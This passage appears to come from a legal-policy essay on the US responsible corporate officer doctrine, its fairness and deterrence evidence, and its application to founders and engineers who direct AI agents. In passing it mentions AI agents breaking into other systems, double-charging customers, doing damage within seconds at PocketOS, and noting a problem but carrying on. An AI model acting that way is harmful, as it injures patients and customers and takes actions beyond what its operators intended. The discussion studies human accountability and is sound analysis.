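The order may not cover the food and drug misdemeanour. It defines its scope as breaches of federal regulations that carry criminal penalties, and Marler points out that the misdemeanour is in a statute. The argument is strongest for cases like Park's, where the Act itself forbids holding food in filthy conditions, and weaker where a company has broken one of the FDA's detailed regulations and the statute sets only the punishment.

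The Department of Justice (2026) has since adopted the order's four factors as its general approach to regulatory offences. In May 2026, HHS (2026), the FDA's parent department, listed 14 criminal offences in the FDA's regulations, seven of them strict liability. It also promised to evaluate alternatives to strict-liability prosecution "where appropriate".

On 30 September 2025, the Justice Department also dissolved the branch that had handled these cases. Its criminal food work moved to a new unit that started with 23 prosecutors, while another division kept the power to bring the same charges.

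Prosecutors still charge the misdemeanour. On 21 May 2026, Abuelito Cheese pleaded guilty to it over a listeria outbreak that put 13 people in hospital and killed one. The company agreed to pay about $1.15 million, but Marler lists no individual defendant. Officers can therefore still be prosecuted, but their practical risk has probably fallen, especially if they did not know about the violation.

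### AI in drug manufacturing

The doctrine already applies to companies that use AI in regulated food or drug work. Hogan Lovells' *Strict liability in the age of AI* argues that *DeCoster* could be a model for convicting an executive who did not know what an AI system had produced. That argument is legally sound because the Act forbids selling an adulterated drug whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty procedure. The article's prediction of more prosecutions is less convincing now because it relied on statements by an official in the previous administration.

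The FDA has already dealt with one such small firm, Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Michigan, which made homeopathic products, including some it sold for shingles and genital herpes. In October 2025, FDA inspectors found insects and filth there and learned that the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. The owner told them she had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. She had also not done a required check that the manufacturing process worked reliably. When inspectors raised this, she replied that the agent had never told her the law required it.

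The FDA called this overreliance on AI in its warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). It held that failing to review the documents the AI had produced was itself a violation, and that an authorised person in the firm's quality unit must check and clear any such output. Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) explains that earlier letters about AI were about whether an AI product was itself a medical device, while this one was about how a manufacturer used AI.

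The letter threatened seizure of the products or a court injunction, not prosecution, and the owner had already stopped making drugs. A prosecutor would have had little trouble proving the elements of the doctrine, since she owned and ran the firm and could have tested the products. But under the 2025 order, her ignorance of the rule would count in her favour, so someone who lets an agent tell them what the law requires may be less likely to face charges than someone who read the regulations. If she resumed production, she could not claim ignorance again, because the warning letter would count against her as the Philadelphia letter did against Park at his trial.

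### A two-person firm

Suppose two founders sell an app that calculates insulin doses. One directs the agents that write the software and decides when to release it, and the other handles customers and finances. An agent changes how the app rounds numbers, nobody checks the change, and several patients inject too much insulin. Software like this can be a medical device under the Act, so the firm may have committed a violation if it skipped the quality controls the FDA requires.

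Prosecutors could prove responsibility and authority more easily against the first founder than against Park. At Park's trial they called an Acme vice president to read out the bylaw describing the chief executive's duties, and Park could point to departments between himself and the warehouse. The founder personally set the agents' task, granted their permissions and approved the release. The founder also could not claim to have relied on dependable subordinates, because nobody else in the firm had the job of checking the agents' work.

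The founder would also find it difficult to claim to have been powerless. The founder could not have read all the code but could have required a test of the dose calculation or delayed the release. The defence would be more plausible if the app relied on an outside company's AI model and that company changed the model after release without warning. Even then, a prosecutor could ask why the founders had built a medical product that a supplier could alter without their approval.

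The second founder's position is less certain. *Park* does not allow a conviction based on a title alone. But under the Ninth Circuit's test for pollution cases, authority over an activity is enough even if the officer never uses it. In a firm of two, either owner can probably stop a software release, so the doctrine could apply to a founder who had never looked at what the agents were doing.

Proving the violation could be harder with the app than it was in Park's case, where Acme had already pleaded guilty and FDA inspectors had found mouse droppings beside the food. Experts would have to show which quality requirement the firm had broken, perhaps from incomplete records of the agents' work.

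Prosecutors could not apply the doctrine to most software. It holds officers responsible for violations of a statute, and no general federal statute makes it a crime to release unsafe software without knowing that it is unsafe. The engineer whose agents charged 3,000 customers twice had ample authority to prevent it, but probably could not be prosecuted under the doctrine because the shop would probably have committed no crime.

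The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access. If AI agents break into another company's systems and no human at the firm running them intended it, that firm has committed no crime under the act for its officers to answer for. At Purdue Pharma, by contrast, employees intended to mislead doctors and patients, so the company had committed a crime that its executives could have prevented.

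Congress would first have to prohibit something specific, such as releasing software that controls payments or heating equipment without certain tests. It could impose strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, as in food law, or require negligence and name responsible officers, as in the Clean Water Act. Under strict liability, the penalties would probably have to stay low. In *DeCoster*, Murphy treated a one-year maximum as acceptable but cited a 1985 decision in which another appeals court found a felony with a two-year maximum too severe. Under the 2025 order, an agency would also need White House review to create any new strict-liability crime by regulation.

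## Is it fair to punish people for violations they did not commit or know about?

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court could send the founder of the insulin app to prison for up to a year over a rounding change that the founder never saw. Critics of the doctrine think such convictions are unjust. They developed their objections with managers of employees in mind, and some are weaker and others stronger when a person directs AI agents instead.

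### No punishment without fault

People generally take a criminal conviction to mean that the convicted person deserves blame, so a lack of fault matters more in a prosecution than in a claim for damages. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in *Dotterweich* (1943), wrote that "guilt is personal" and that courts should not lightly attribute it to someone with no bad intention or awareness of wrongdoing. He would have allowed such a conviction only if Congress had clearly authorized it.

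The *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Dornan, Keisler and colleagues, 2017), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the *DeCoster* egg case, contrasts the *Park* doctrine with ordinary strict liability. A pharmacist who mislabels a bottle by mistake has no guilty mind, but did mislabel the bottle. An officer convicted under *Park* may not have known about the violation or done anything to cause it. The petition describes the officer's crime as "having an oversight role in an organization that violates the law".

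The lawyers accept that similar offences have existed since the nineteenth century, but argue that courts punished them only with fines. Pennsylvania's highest court made this distinction in 1959, when it upheld a tavern owner's fine but struck out his prison sentence. His staff had sold beer to minors without his knowledge.

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that it is fair to punish people only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law, because they can then avoid punishment by choosing to obey. He thought courts could fairly punish carelessness too, if the defendant failed to take precautions that any reasonable person would have taken and that this particular defendant was capable of taking.

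The main reply to the objection is that officers are guilty of their own carelessness, not of somebody else's crime. Judge Raymond Gruender took this view in the Eighth Circuit's *DeCoster* decision, noting that the Supreme Court in *Park* had described a duty requiring "no more care than society might reasonably expect". His constitutional doubts about prison therefore applied only to officers who had not been negligent. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented in *Park*, also read the majority as adopting a negligence standard, but objected that the trial judge had given the jury a different one.

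Aagaard (2006), in *A Fresh Look at the Responsible Relation Doctrine*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The criminal law can punish people for failing to do what their job requires, such as a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer. Aagaard, then a Justice Department attorney, argues that the doctrine applies this rule to managers. In his view, the doctrine determines whose failure counts as an act, while each statute determines what state of mind the crime requires. He would therefore apply the doctrine well beyond food and drugs, to anyone whose employer gives them the job of preventing a violation.

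Aagaard shows that the officer has done something the law can count as an act, but that alone does not establish fault. Under a strict-liability statute, an officer who took every precaution a careful person would take could still be guilty, unless preventing the violation was impossible. Convicting that officer would violate Hart's principle, but convicting negligent officers such as the DeCosters would not.

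Martin Petrin objects to the doctrine for a different reason. He argues that it gives managers duties that properly belong to the company, and in *Circumscribing the "Prosecutor's Ticket to Tag the Elite"* (2012) he would confine it to rare, clearly defined statutory offences involving intentional or knowing misconduct. That would spare the DeCosters, who did not know about the contamination. But the doctrine would then add little, because prosecutors can already convict people who knew, as they did with the two Volkswagen employees.

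### What an officer accepts with the job

The Supreme Court defended the doctrine mainly by arguing that customers cannot protect themselves, whereas the head of a drug company can at least find out how the company makes its pills. In *Park* the Court added that the standard was demanding, but that the public could expect it of people who voluntarily take positions of authority in businesses that affect health. They also receive the pay and power that come with the position.

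The public's helplessness is a good reason to give somebody in the company a duty to prevent harm. It is a weaker reason to convict a person who performed that duty well, since fining the company or compensating the victims would also protect the public to some extent. Consent is also a weak reason, because accepting a job with a known risk of conviction does not make a person blameworthy when the risk materialises. Sepinwall (2014), in *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility*, counts consent among the failed justifications for the doctrine. Still, choice matters to Hart's idea of a fair opportunity, because someone who can turn down the post, or demand a larger safety budget before taking it, has more chance to avoid punishment than someone who cannot.

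Amy Sepinwall, a legal scholar and philosopher, defends the doctrine without claiming that the officer was careless. Sepinwall (2015), in *Crossing the Fault Line in Corporate Criminal Law*, starts from how companies reward executives. PepsiCo's chief executive qualified for a bonus in 2005 because the company met its earnings target, and nobody had to show that he had caused the result. Sepinwall's other example is Flamin' Hot Cheetos, which, according to a popular account, a janitor invented at Frito-Lay, a PepsiCo subsidiary. People would congratulate the company's president on such a success even though he had no part in the recipe. Frito-Lay has since disputed the account, but the argument depends only on such a case being possible.

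Sepinwall explains this by the loyalty companies expect of their executives. Executives are supposed to see themselves as part of a shared project, so they share in its crimes as well as its successes. Their blame increases with the commitment their position demands. It does not depend on what they caused or could have prevented, and they can share blame for a crime committed before they joined the company.

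Sepinwall would not send such people to prison. At most, they would be convicted and have to apologize publicly and surrender all bonuses for the period of the crime to a fund for victims.

The demand to give up the bonus is persuasive, because executives who accept money for successes they did not cause can hardly complain about losing it over a crime they did not cause. The conviction is harder to justify. A company may pay a bonus for almost any reason, but the state owes the people it convicts an explanation of why they deserve condemnation. Loyalty to an organisation that turned out to be committing a crime does not seem to be enough, at least if the executive had no reason to suspect the crime. Even without prison, a conviction can do great damage. The government barred the three Purdue executives from federal health programmes after their convictions.

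### Fair warning

Even a justified rule can be unfair if people cannot tell in advance whether it applies to them. Justice Murphy thought everyone was entitled to an unequivocal warning from Congress, but the majority in *Dotterweich* expressly declined to say which employees stood in a responsible relation to a violation. Dornan and colleagues note that the FDA regulates about a quarter of the American economy, and that the relevant section of the Act contains 55 prohibitions. They argue that the doctrine makes so much innocent conduct criminal that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

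*Park* partly addresses the fairness concern by requiring that officers had authority over the violation and allowing them to argue that they were powerless to prevent it. To address the rest, Sepinwall proposes that prosecutors first establish a genuine crime by the company, charge only an executive whom people would credit when the company does well, and seek a penalty in proportion to the blame.

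These guidelines would help a prosecutor who wanted to act fairly, but they would not tell an officer how much checking is enough, which is what someone trying to obey the law most needs to know. The uncertainty is tolerable in food and drug companies because detailed regulations and repeated inspections show managers roughly what the FDA expects. Park, for example, had received two letters from the FDA.

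### Two careful managers

Suppose two managers run identical warehouses with equally good pest control. Builders demolish the house next to one warehouse, and mice move in the week before an inspection. Under strict liability, the manager of that warehouse may be guilty and the other is not, although both were equally careful.

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem moral luck in 1976. In one of Nagel's examples, a drunk driver's car swerves onto a pavement. The driver is guilty of a death if somebody is there, but only of a fairly minor offence if nobody is. Most legal systems accept this difference. The philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1989 that this resembles a lottery in which everyone who does the same wrong faces the same chance of a heavy punishment.

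Lewis's comparison may excuse unequal treatment of two drunk drivers, since both chose to take the risk. It does not excuse treating the two warehouse managers unequally, because neither did anything that would justify entering them in the lottery. Neither manager would be guilty under a negligence rule. Luck would still play some part, because prosecutors are more likely to notice a careless manager whose customers fall ill. People had fallen ill in six of the seven misdemeanour cases on Bill Marler's list.

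Sepinwall thinks the amount of harm should affect the penalty anyway. She imagines two firms that hide equally probable risks from their investors, with much larger losses at one firm. The investors who lost more have reason to resent that firm's executives more, and she argues the punishment should reflect this. Her example concerns firms that deceived people, so it supports punishing greater harm more severely only when someone has done wrong.

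### Blaming the nearest person

The people closest to an accident often receive more blame than their control over it justifies. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the paper's cases, the human operator takes the blame and the automated system keeps its reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of its core melted. They thought the reactor had too much water, because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level and the instrument they relied on was misleading. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that set off the accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

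In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot began to correct the mistake, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun to replace that type of sensor. Elish adds that pilots who mostly monitor automation lose the skills they need when it fails.

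The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots did make serious mistakes, which Elish does not deny, but it is unfair to treat those mistakes as the whole explanation. In the 2018 Uber crash, the backup driver was at fault for not watching the road, but the car's software had also misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Soon afterward, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault.

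Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. But prosecutors and juries share those perceptions, and a doctrine that makes authority the test of guilt could reinforce them. American aviation rules already make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the software does.

### Supervising agents instead of employees

The objection about fault is strongest in a large organisation, where executives are far from the work and may not know about violations. The appeals court that ordered a new trial for Park thought it manifestly unjust to hold him liable for the wrongs of 36,000 employees merely because of his position. The insulin app's founder instructs the agents directly, with no employees in between. A large company has to delegate, but a founder who delegates everything to agents has chosen to work without colleagues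 who might notice a mistake.

The argument that officers are punished for other people's conduct is also much weaker when AI agents replace employees. In the Pennsylvania case, a bartender or some other employee had sold the beer. If an AI agent takes the orders, there is no employee's offence to attribute to the owner, and a prosecutor could argue that the owner sold the beer using a tool. As Gruender noted, courts can imprison people under strict liability for what they do themselves. Owners who replace their staff with agents might therefore lose a constitutional protection even though they know no more than before about what happens in their business.

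Hart's condition of a fair opportunity is harder to assess because agents differ from employees in ways that affect what a supervisor can do. A manager can expect a trained nurse to know that a wrong dose may kill, worry about losing a licence, and object to a dangerous instruction. Courts also have long experience deciding when it was reasonable to rely on a qualified colleague. An agent has no licence to lose, and it may note a problem and carry on, as one did in the Hugging Face incident. A second opinion from another copy of the same model is worth less than one from another person. The supplier can also change the model overnight, while employees rarely change so suddenly.

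In other respects, agents are easier to supervise. An employer cannot test a new accountant for every possible mistake, but an engineer can run an agent thousands of times in a test copy of the system. The engineer can also cut off access to anything the agent does not need. These precautions work only if they are taken in advance, because an agent can do damage in seconds, as the one at PocketOS did.

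A court applying Hart's questions should therefore look mainly at what founders did before starting the agents. Founders who gave an unpredictable agent access to real patients' doses, without testing it or limiting what it could do, had a fair opportunity to avoid the harm. Their formal power to read every line of code is a poor reason to convict them, because it gave them little real control over most of the code.

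In a small team, it is almost always clear who directed the agents, but it is harder to say what that person should have done. Food companies have known for decades how to keep mice out of a warehouse, but leading software firms disagree about whether anyone should read the code an agent writes, so a jury would have no settled practice to compare with a founder's. Clear responsibility could also make enforcement less even, because a founder working alone would be much easier to convict than the head of a large company whose engineers took the same risks.

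Luck also plays a more obvious part. Two founders can give the same instruction to the same model and receive different code, because a model's output varies between attempts. If only one version contains the dangerous rounding error, strict liability makes only the founder who received it a criminal, although both did the same thing.

Agents also offer a partial remedy that employees do not, because investigators could repeat the instruction many times and count how often the error appeared. An error in a third of attempts would suggest that the founder took a large risk, while one in a hundred thousand would look like bad luck. The investigators would need a complete record of what the agent had seen, and the supplier would have to keep the old model available.

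The case for holding people responsible because of the benefits they accept is stronger for founders who use agents, because they keep the money they would have spent on staff and choose the pace of the work. Patients cannot inspect the app, just as they cannot inspect a pill. Sepinwall's argument from loyalty hardly applies to a person who works alone and has no colleagues to be loyal to. It applies better to the insulin firm's second founder, who looked after the finances and never saw the agents' work, but shares the firm's profits and would share its blame.

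### The founder and the junior engineer

Most people who direct agents are not founders. Suppose the insulin firm grows, and the founder hires a junior engineer to approve the agents' changes. The engineer works at the rate Microsoft's Cowork team once reached, which leaves less than four minutes for each change. The founder still decides what the agents can access and when each version goes to patients. The junior engineer then approves the change that alters the rounding.

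Both people directed agents in the broad sense, but the competing views of the doctrine treat them very differently.

| View of the doctrine | The founder | The junior engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, as the FDA reads *Park* | Guilty, because the founder could have required a test or delayed the release | Possibly guilty, because the engineer could have rejected the change |
| Negligence, as Gruender reads *Park* | Guilty if a careful founder would have required a test of the doses | Guilty only if a careful engineer with the same few minutes would have caught the error |
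| Failure to perform a duty of the job, as Aagaard argues | Open to conviction, since preventing violations is part of running the firm | Open to conviction, since the employer assigned the checking |
| Shared responsibility, as Sepinwall argues | Open to conviction without any carelessness, but not to prison | Probably not guilty, since a junior post demands too little commitment |
| Knowing misconduct only, as Petrin proposes | Not guilty without knowledge of the violation | Not guilty without knowledge of the violation |

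The strict reading and Aagaard's account pose the greatest risk to the junior engineer, because under both, an assigned task can count as proof of control. The engineer could click "reject", but may have had no time to read the change, no access to the dose tests and no authority to slow the agents down. The engineer would then be in Elish's crumple zone, blamed for a system they had little control over. An employer could even create the job so that someone's name would appear on every release.

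A negligence rule avoids this only if the court considers the engineer's actual conditions, as Hart's second question requires. If the court asked what a careful engineer with unlimited time would have noticed, it would convict almost anyone who approved the change. Holding the founder to that stricter standard is fairer, because the founder chose the quota, the tests and the number of agents.

Founders can also be crumple zones if prosecutors charge them alone for an error caused by a supplier's unannounced change to the model. The junior engineer did not choose the pace of the work, but could have told the founder that four minutes was not enough. That message would be good evidence that the engineer took care, and it would count against a founder who ignored it.

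## Does the threat of personal liability make managers more careful?

Preventing harm is one of the main reasons for holding managers liable, but even a fair punishment may not do that. The founder of the insulin app decides how much to spend on testing the dose calculation, and has more reason to pay for tests if they could lose their savings or go to prison over a wrong dose. But they might instead collect paperwork to show a court, or hand the job to somebody who worries less.

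It is hard to find out which reaction is more common. Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin point out in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* that the US government measures the rates of most crimes but not of corporate crime, so nobody can easily tell whether a policy deters it. *Building Better Compliance*, a commentary on their article, argues that too much enforcement is still based on "aphorisms and hunches."

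The most convincing studies therefore use legal changes that altered exposure to liability for some managers or companies but not others. Researchers compare how the two groups behaved before and after the change, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If the groups followed similar trends before the change and diverged afterward, the law is the likely reason. The comparison can be misleading if something else happened to only one of the groups at the same time.

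### Bankers who married after the law changed

In early nineteenth-century New England, a husband usually gained control of his wife's personal property when they married, and his creditors could take it to pay his debts. The states passed laws that protected the property of women who married afterwards. Two men running similar banks could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on whether they married before or after the law.

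If a national bank failed, its shareholders lost their investment and might also have to pay its creditors up to the face value of their shares. Managers usually held shares themselves, so they could lose money as well as their jobs.

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after such a law borrowed more relative to their own capital, were slower to admit losses in their accounts, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. In the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878, they lost more capital and deposits than other banks. The depression makes the evidence more persuasive, because risky lending can look like good management until borrowers stop repaying.

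Men who married later were younger, and younger bankers might take more risks anyway. But age alone would not explain why the measured effect was largest among bankers whose liability had fallen the most. Still, bankers with a lot of property to protect may have differed from others in ways the surviving records don't capture.

Koudijs and colleagues found no evidence that limiting liability increased investment, a benefit it might have brought if bankers with less to fear had financed useful ventures that others refused.

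The study is the best evidence that personal exposure affects how managers behave, but the exposure was financial. If their bank failed, these bankers were liable for part of its debts, whether or not they had been careless. They did not risk prison for a violation they knew nothing about, and their liability did not depend on a prosecutor choosing to pursue them.

### Directors in Nevada

In 2001, Nevada sharply reduced the personal liability of directors and officers for failing in their duties to the company. The statute excludes personal liability even for gross negligence, meaning a serious departure from ordinary care. Nevada's Supreme Court therefore ruled for the former directors of a failed Nevada insurance company when a state official sued them for gross negligence, according to Justia's *Business Law Opinion Summaries*.

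Donelson and Yust, in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, compared Nevada companies with others before and after the 2001 change. The value of Nevada companies fell, especially where investors already had little protection. Operating performance worsened, and chief executives' pay became less closely tied to results. Nevada companies also had to correct errors in their published accounts more often.

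Of these results, the increase in errors comes closest to measuring care, because a mistake in the accounts usually means that somebody failed to check something. Investors, by contrast, can mark down a company simply because they expect managers to enrich themselves.

The study's main weakness is timing. Technology shares were crashing in 2001, and Congress tightened the rules on company accounts the next year. Both affected the whole country, but Nevada attracted an unusual mix of companies, which may have reacted differently. Nevada's law also changed only what managers owe to the company and its shareholders. It did not protect engineers who carelessly injure strangers, so the study cannot show how engineers would respond to such protection.

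Delaware, where most large American public companies are incorporated, has also let companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness since 1986, and extended this to some officers in 2022. *Nevada v. Delaware* (2024) describes a further round of changes, in which Delaware loosened its rules, Nevada responded with a law that protected managers much more, and Texas joined the competition. It warns of a race to the bottom. The effects of these later laws will be hard to measure, partly because a company that moves to Nevada for its protection may already have had a reason to want it.

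### Companies that do not pay for cleaning up

A well-known study of pollution shows more clearly what people cut when someone else will bear the loss, though it concerns companies rather than managers. The main American law on contaminated land makes polluters pay for cleaning it up. Until 1998, some federal appeals courts made it fairly easy to hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's pollution. The Supreme Court overruled them that year in *United States v. Bestfoods*, giving parent companies in those parts of the country protection that others already had.

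Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference between regions. After the ruling, subsidiaries of the newly protected parents released 5% to 9% more toxic emissions. These subsidiaries seem to have spent less on equipment that reduces pollution, and there was no evidence that they produced more goods. Akey and Appel attribute the increase to the less solvent subsidiaries, which were the most likely to be unable to pay for a cleanup themselves.

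Plants report their own emissions, so the figures may contain errors, and the study does not measure harm to health. It also cannot show what would have happened if individual managers had been liable. Managers at the parent companies would not have personally paid for the cleanup before or after the ruling. They were responding to a change in their employer's costs, so making companies pay can improve prevention even where nobody is personally at risk.

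### Prosecuting managers for deaths at work

South Korea has tested criminal liability for managers on a large scale. According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, its *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) covers business owners and senior managers whose failure to take required safety measures leads to deaths or serious injuries. After a death, the penalty is at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won. Unlike the *Park* doctrine, the Act applies only when managers breach their own duties.

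The Act took effect in January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees and for construction projects worth more than 5 billion won. Smaller businesses and projects had two more years to prepare. Park, Woo and Lee, writing in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, used this delay to compare the two groups from 2017 to 2023. They found no statistically significant nationwide fall in injuries or deaths, but rates of work-related disease fell significantly in construction.

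Many such diseases take years to develop, so a fall within two years might partly reflect which cases workers reported. The result for deaths is also inconclusive, because deaths are rare enough that a modest improvement could go undetected. The government had also announced the Act a year before it took effect, so large companies may have started improving early, which would make the difference after January 2022 look smaller.

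The raw figures are weak evidence that the Act reduced deaths. The Korea Times (2025) reported 510 deaths in the first three quarters of 2022, 459 in the same period of 2023 and 443 in 2024, but 457 in 2025, after penalties had become heavier. According to Daum's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*, the labour ministry declined to credit the Act for the fall in 2023, most of which came from small workplaces that the Act did not yet cover.

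No study appears to have measured whether the *Park* doctrine itself makes managers more careful. There are few convictions to study, and Cadwalader's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* (2017) notes that prosecutors rarely use the doctrine to seek prison for supervisors. The doctrine has also applied to the whole American food and drug industry since 1943, so there is no similar group of managers outside it to compare.

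Even a prominent case provides little evidence on whether the threat of personal liability makes managers more careful. If other egg producers became more careful after the Quality Egg outbreak, they may have been reacting to the publicity or to the federal egg safety rule that took effect the same summer. A judge didn't send the DeCosters to prison until several years later. There is similarly little evidence about managers prosecuted for environmental crimes, because most research on environmental enforcement measures the behavior of companies rather than individual managers.

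### How severe and how likely

The strength of a threat depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of receiving it. Suppose that skipping the insulin app's dose tests would save the founder $20,000 but carry a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine. The fine would cost $1,000 on average, so a founder who cared only about money would skip the tests. Doubling either the fine or the chance would raise the average cost to $2,000, but people may respond differently to the two changes.

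Criminologists who study street crime have generally found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* adds that would-be offenders largely underestimate their chances of being caught, but cautions that these findings may not carry over to companies.

The research on companies is less clear. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reviewed the evidence in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* and concluded that it "fails to show a consistent deterrent effect of punitive sanctions" on either individuals or companies (quoted in the NYU article). In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey et al. (2016) combined 58 studies and found that, of the measures governments used alone, only regulatory policy, such as inspections, had a significant effect on companies. The results varied from study to study. Combinations of measures deterred offending consistently.

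These reviews don't prove that punishment is useless. According to CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Department of Justice summary, the finding on companies came from ten studies that compared companies at a single point in time. Regulators punish the worst companies most, so heavily punished companies can also be the ones that offend most, even if punishment works.

Better evidence on likelihood comes from China. *Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors' Monitoring* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studies independent directors, who sit on a company's board but do not work for the company and are supposed to supervise its managers. It examines what these directors do after regulators penalise someone they used to sit with on another board. The law has not changed and the directors have done nothing wrong, but punishment now seems more real to them.

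Ding and colleagues studied 878,193 proposals at 3,728 companies between 2004 and 2019. They compared directors who knew someone who had been penalised with directors at the same company in the same quarter who did not. After the penalty, a connected director's chance of dissenting from a proposal rose by about half a percentage point and stayed higher for five years. The average dissent rate was only 0.27%, so a typical director would go from about three dissents per thousand votes to seven or eight.

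The comparison within one company rules out many other explanations. But dissent is an imperfect measure of care. A director who votes against a proposal may have studied it closely, or may only want a written record of the objection. The penalty could also have taught the connected directors about both the severity and the likelihood of punishment.

Korea is closer to the opposite case. Its penalties are heavy, but managers may doubt they will ever face them. After about three years of the Act, the National Assembly's research service examined all 1,252 suspected violations. The Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee* reports that 73% of the cases were still under investigation. Courts acquitted 10.7% of defendants, more than three times the rate in criminal cases generally, and suspended 85.7% of the sentences. The average fine was 72.8 million won, about 7% of the maximum.

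Korean judges have also asked prosecutors to connect a top manager's own decisions to the accident. The Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* describes the trial of Jeong Dowon, the chairman of Sampyo Industries, over a quarry collapse two days after the Act took effect. The company had a separate chief executive, who had a safety department and budget, and site managers chose the digging methods. The court acquitted the chairman in February 2026 because it found too little evidence that he had made those decisions. In another case, after a battery factory fire killed 23 people, an appeals court cut the chief executive's sentence to four years, partly because the safety rules did not clearly require emergency exits on every floor.

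American prosecutors have had similar trouble with fraud. *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) reports that judges and juries have often rejected the government's most important cases even when the proof was strong. Over a dozen prosecutions outside finance produced only one prison sentence, although sentencing rules now routinely allow very long terms. The article examines trial records and does not measure deterrence, but it suggests that raising the maximum sentence would do little to deter fraud while convictions remain so uncertain.

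The New England bankers fit this pattern. Marital property laws changed how much a banker could lose but not how often banks failed, so the study is evidence that severity matters. Severity may have mattered because bankers whose banks failed were likely to face the penalty. A 20-year maximum sentence that courts hardly ever impose gives a manager much less reason to change anything.

### What liability costs

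Personal liability can also drive away people whom companies need. In November 2021, a court in Guangzhou ordered Kangmei Pharmaceutical to pay investors about 2.5 billion yuan for publishing fraudulent accounts. It also held five independent directors liable for part of that sum, although they had not taken part in the fraud. According to Glass Lewis' *China's Independent Director System Faces Reforms*, the three who had endorsed the annual reports were each liable for 10%, about 246 million yuan or $34 million, and the two who had endorsed only a half-year report were liable for 5%. These amounts were far more than the company had ever paid them.

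Within ten days, independent directors of at least 20 listed companies resigned, according to Fortune's *A Chinese court fined five independent directors hundreds of millions of dollars* (2021). Most companies cited personal reasons. Some boards fell below the legal minimum of one-third independent directors. *Outside Directors of Chinese Firms Are Getting Hard to Find* (Liao, 2021) described companies struggling to replace those who left because the risk now outweighed the pay.

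Twenty companies is a small share of the more than 4,000 on the two exchanges, and some directors would have resigned anyway. The greater worry is that directors resigned more often from companies that regulators had recently penalised or questioned, and from companies with weak internal controls, because those companies most needed independent supervision.

Some departures may not have hurt the companies. *Do the unusual resignations of independent directors affect auditors' professional judgment?* suggests that directors may have resigned because they had not been supervising properly. A director who leaves on learning that the job carries real duties was probably not checking much, but the company gains only if a better director replaces them.

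The Kangmei judgment also frightened people who did not control the companies. *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* (2026) argues that the Chinese market still cannot deter fraud by controlling shareholders, and that the law was slow to recognise the liability of people who run a company from behind the scenes. Heavy liability on outsiders may persuade them to object more often or leave, but it does not directly change the incentives of the person who plans the fraud.

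Managers who stay may protect themselves instead of their workers. The Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* takes its title from a complaint by someone in the construction industry about how companies responded to the Korean Act. Records can help people follow safety procedures, but they can also serve mainly to show prosecutors that the boss had a system. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the new paperwork serves each purpose.

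There is limited evidence that liability discourages investment. According to the Asia Business Daily, a study in the *Journal of Asian Economics* by Kyunghyun Kim and Sungmin Seo found that the Korean Act can raise companies' short-term costs and uncertainty and may discourage long-term spending on environmental and social goals. This does not show that the Act reduces innovation. In New England, protecting bankers from liability did not measurably increase investment, so liability had probably not been reducing it much.

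### Judging the decision or the result

How courts judge managers may matter as much as how heavily they punish them. In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their judgements to someone. Accountability did not reliably make people think better. Participants who knew the other person's views often just agreed with them, and those who had already made up their minds tended to look for arguments to defend themselves.

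Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they learn in advance that they will answer to a well-informed person whose opinions they don't know and who cares more about how they decide than about one particular result. Psychologists use "process accountability" for being judged on how you decide and "outcome accountability" for being judged only on the result.

In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, participants acted as managers who had put money into a product that was selling badly, and then decided how to spend a second sum. Those who expected to be judged on how they made the decision put less into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on the results. People who fear a bad outcome may keep backing a mistake because stopping would mean admitting it.

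The experiments give some support to negligence rules, which are closer to process accountability, over strict liability, which is closer to outcome accountability. Under strict liability, precautions don't protect a founder from guilt, so the founder has less reason to record doubts about a release and may hesitate to withdraw it.

But the comparison is loose, because participants were often students and risked embarrassment rather than their savings. Process accountability is not always better, either. Experiments published in 2011 by Bart de Langhe and colleagues found that it improved judgement on simple tasks, where each piece of information could be weighed separately, but not on complicated ones, where the pieces interacted. Software faults are often complicated in this way, as the online shop's double charges were.

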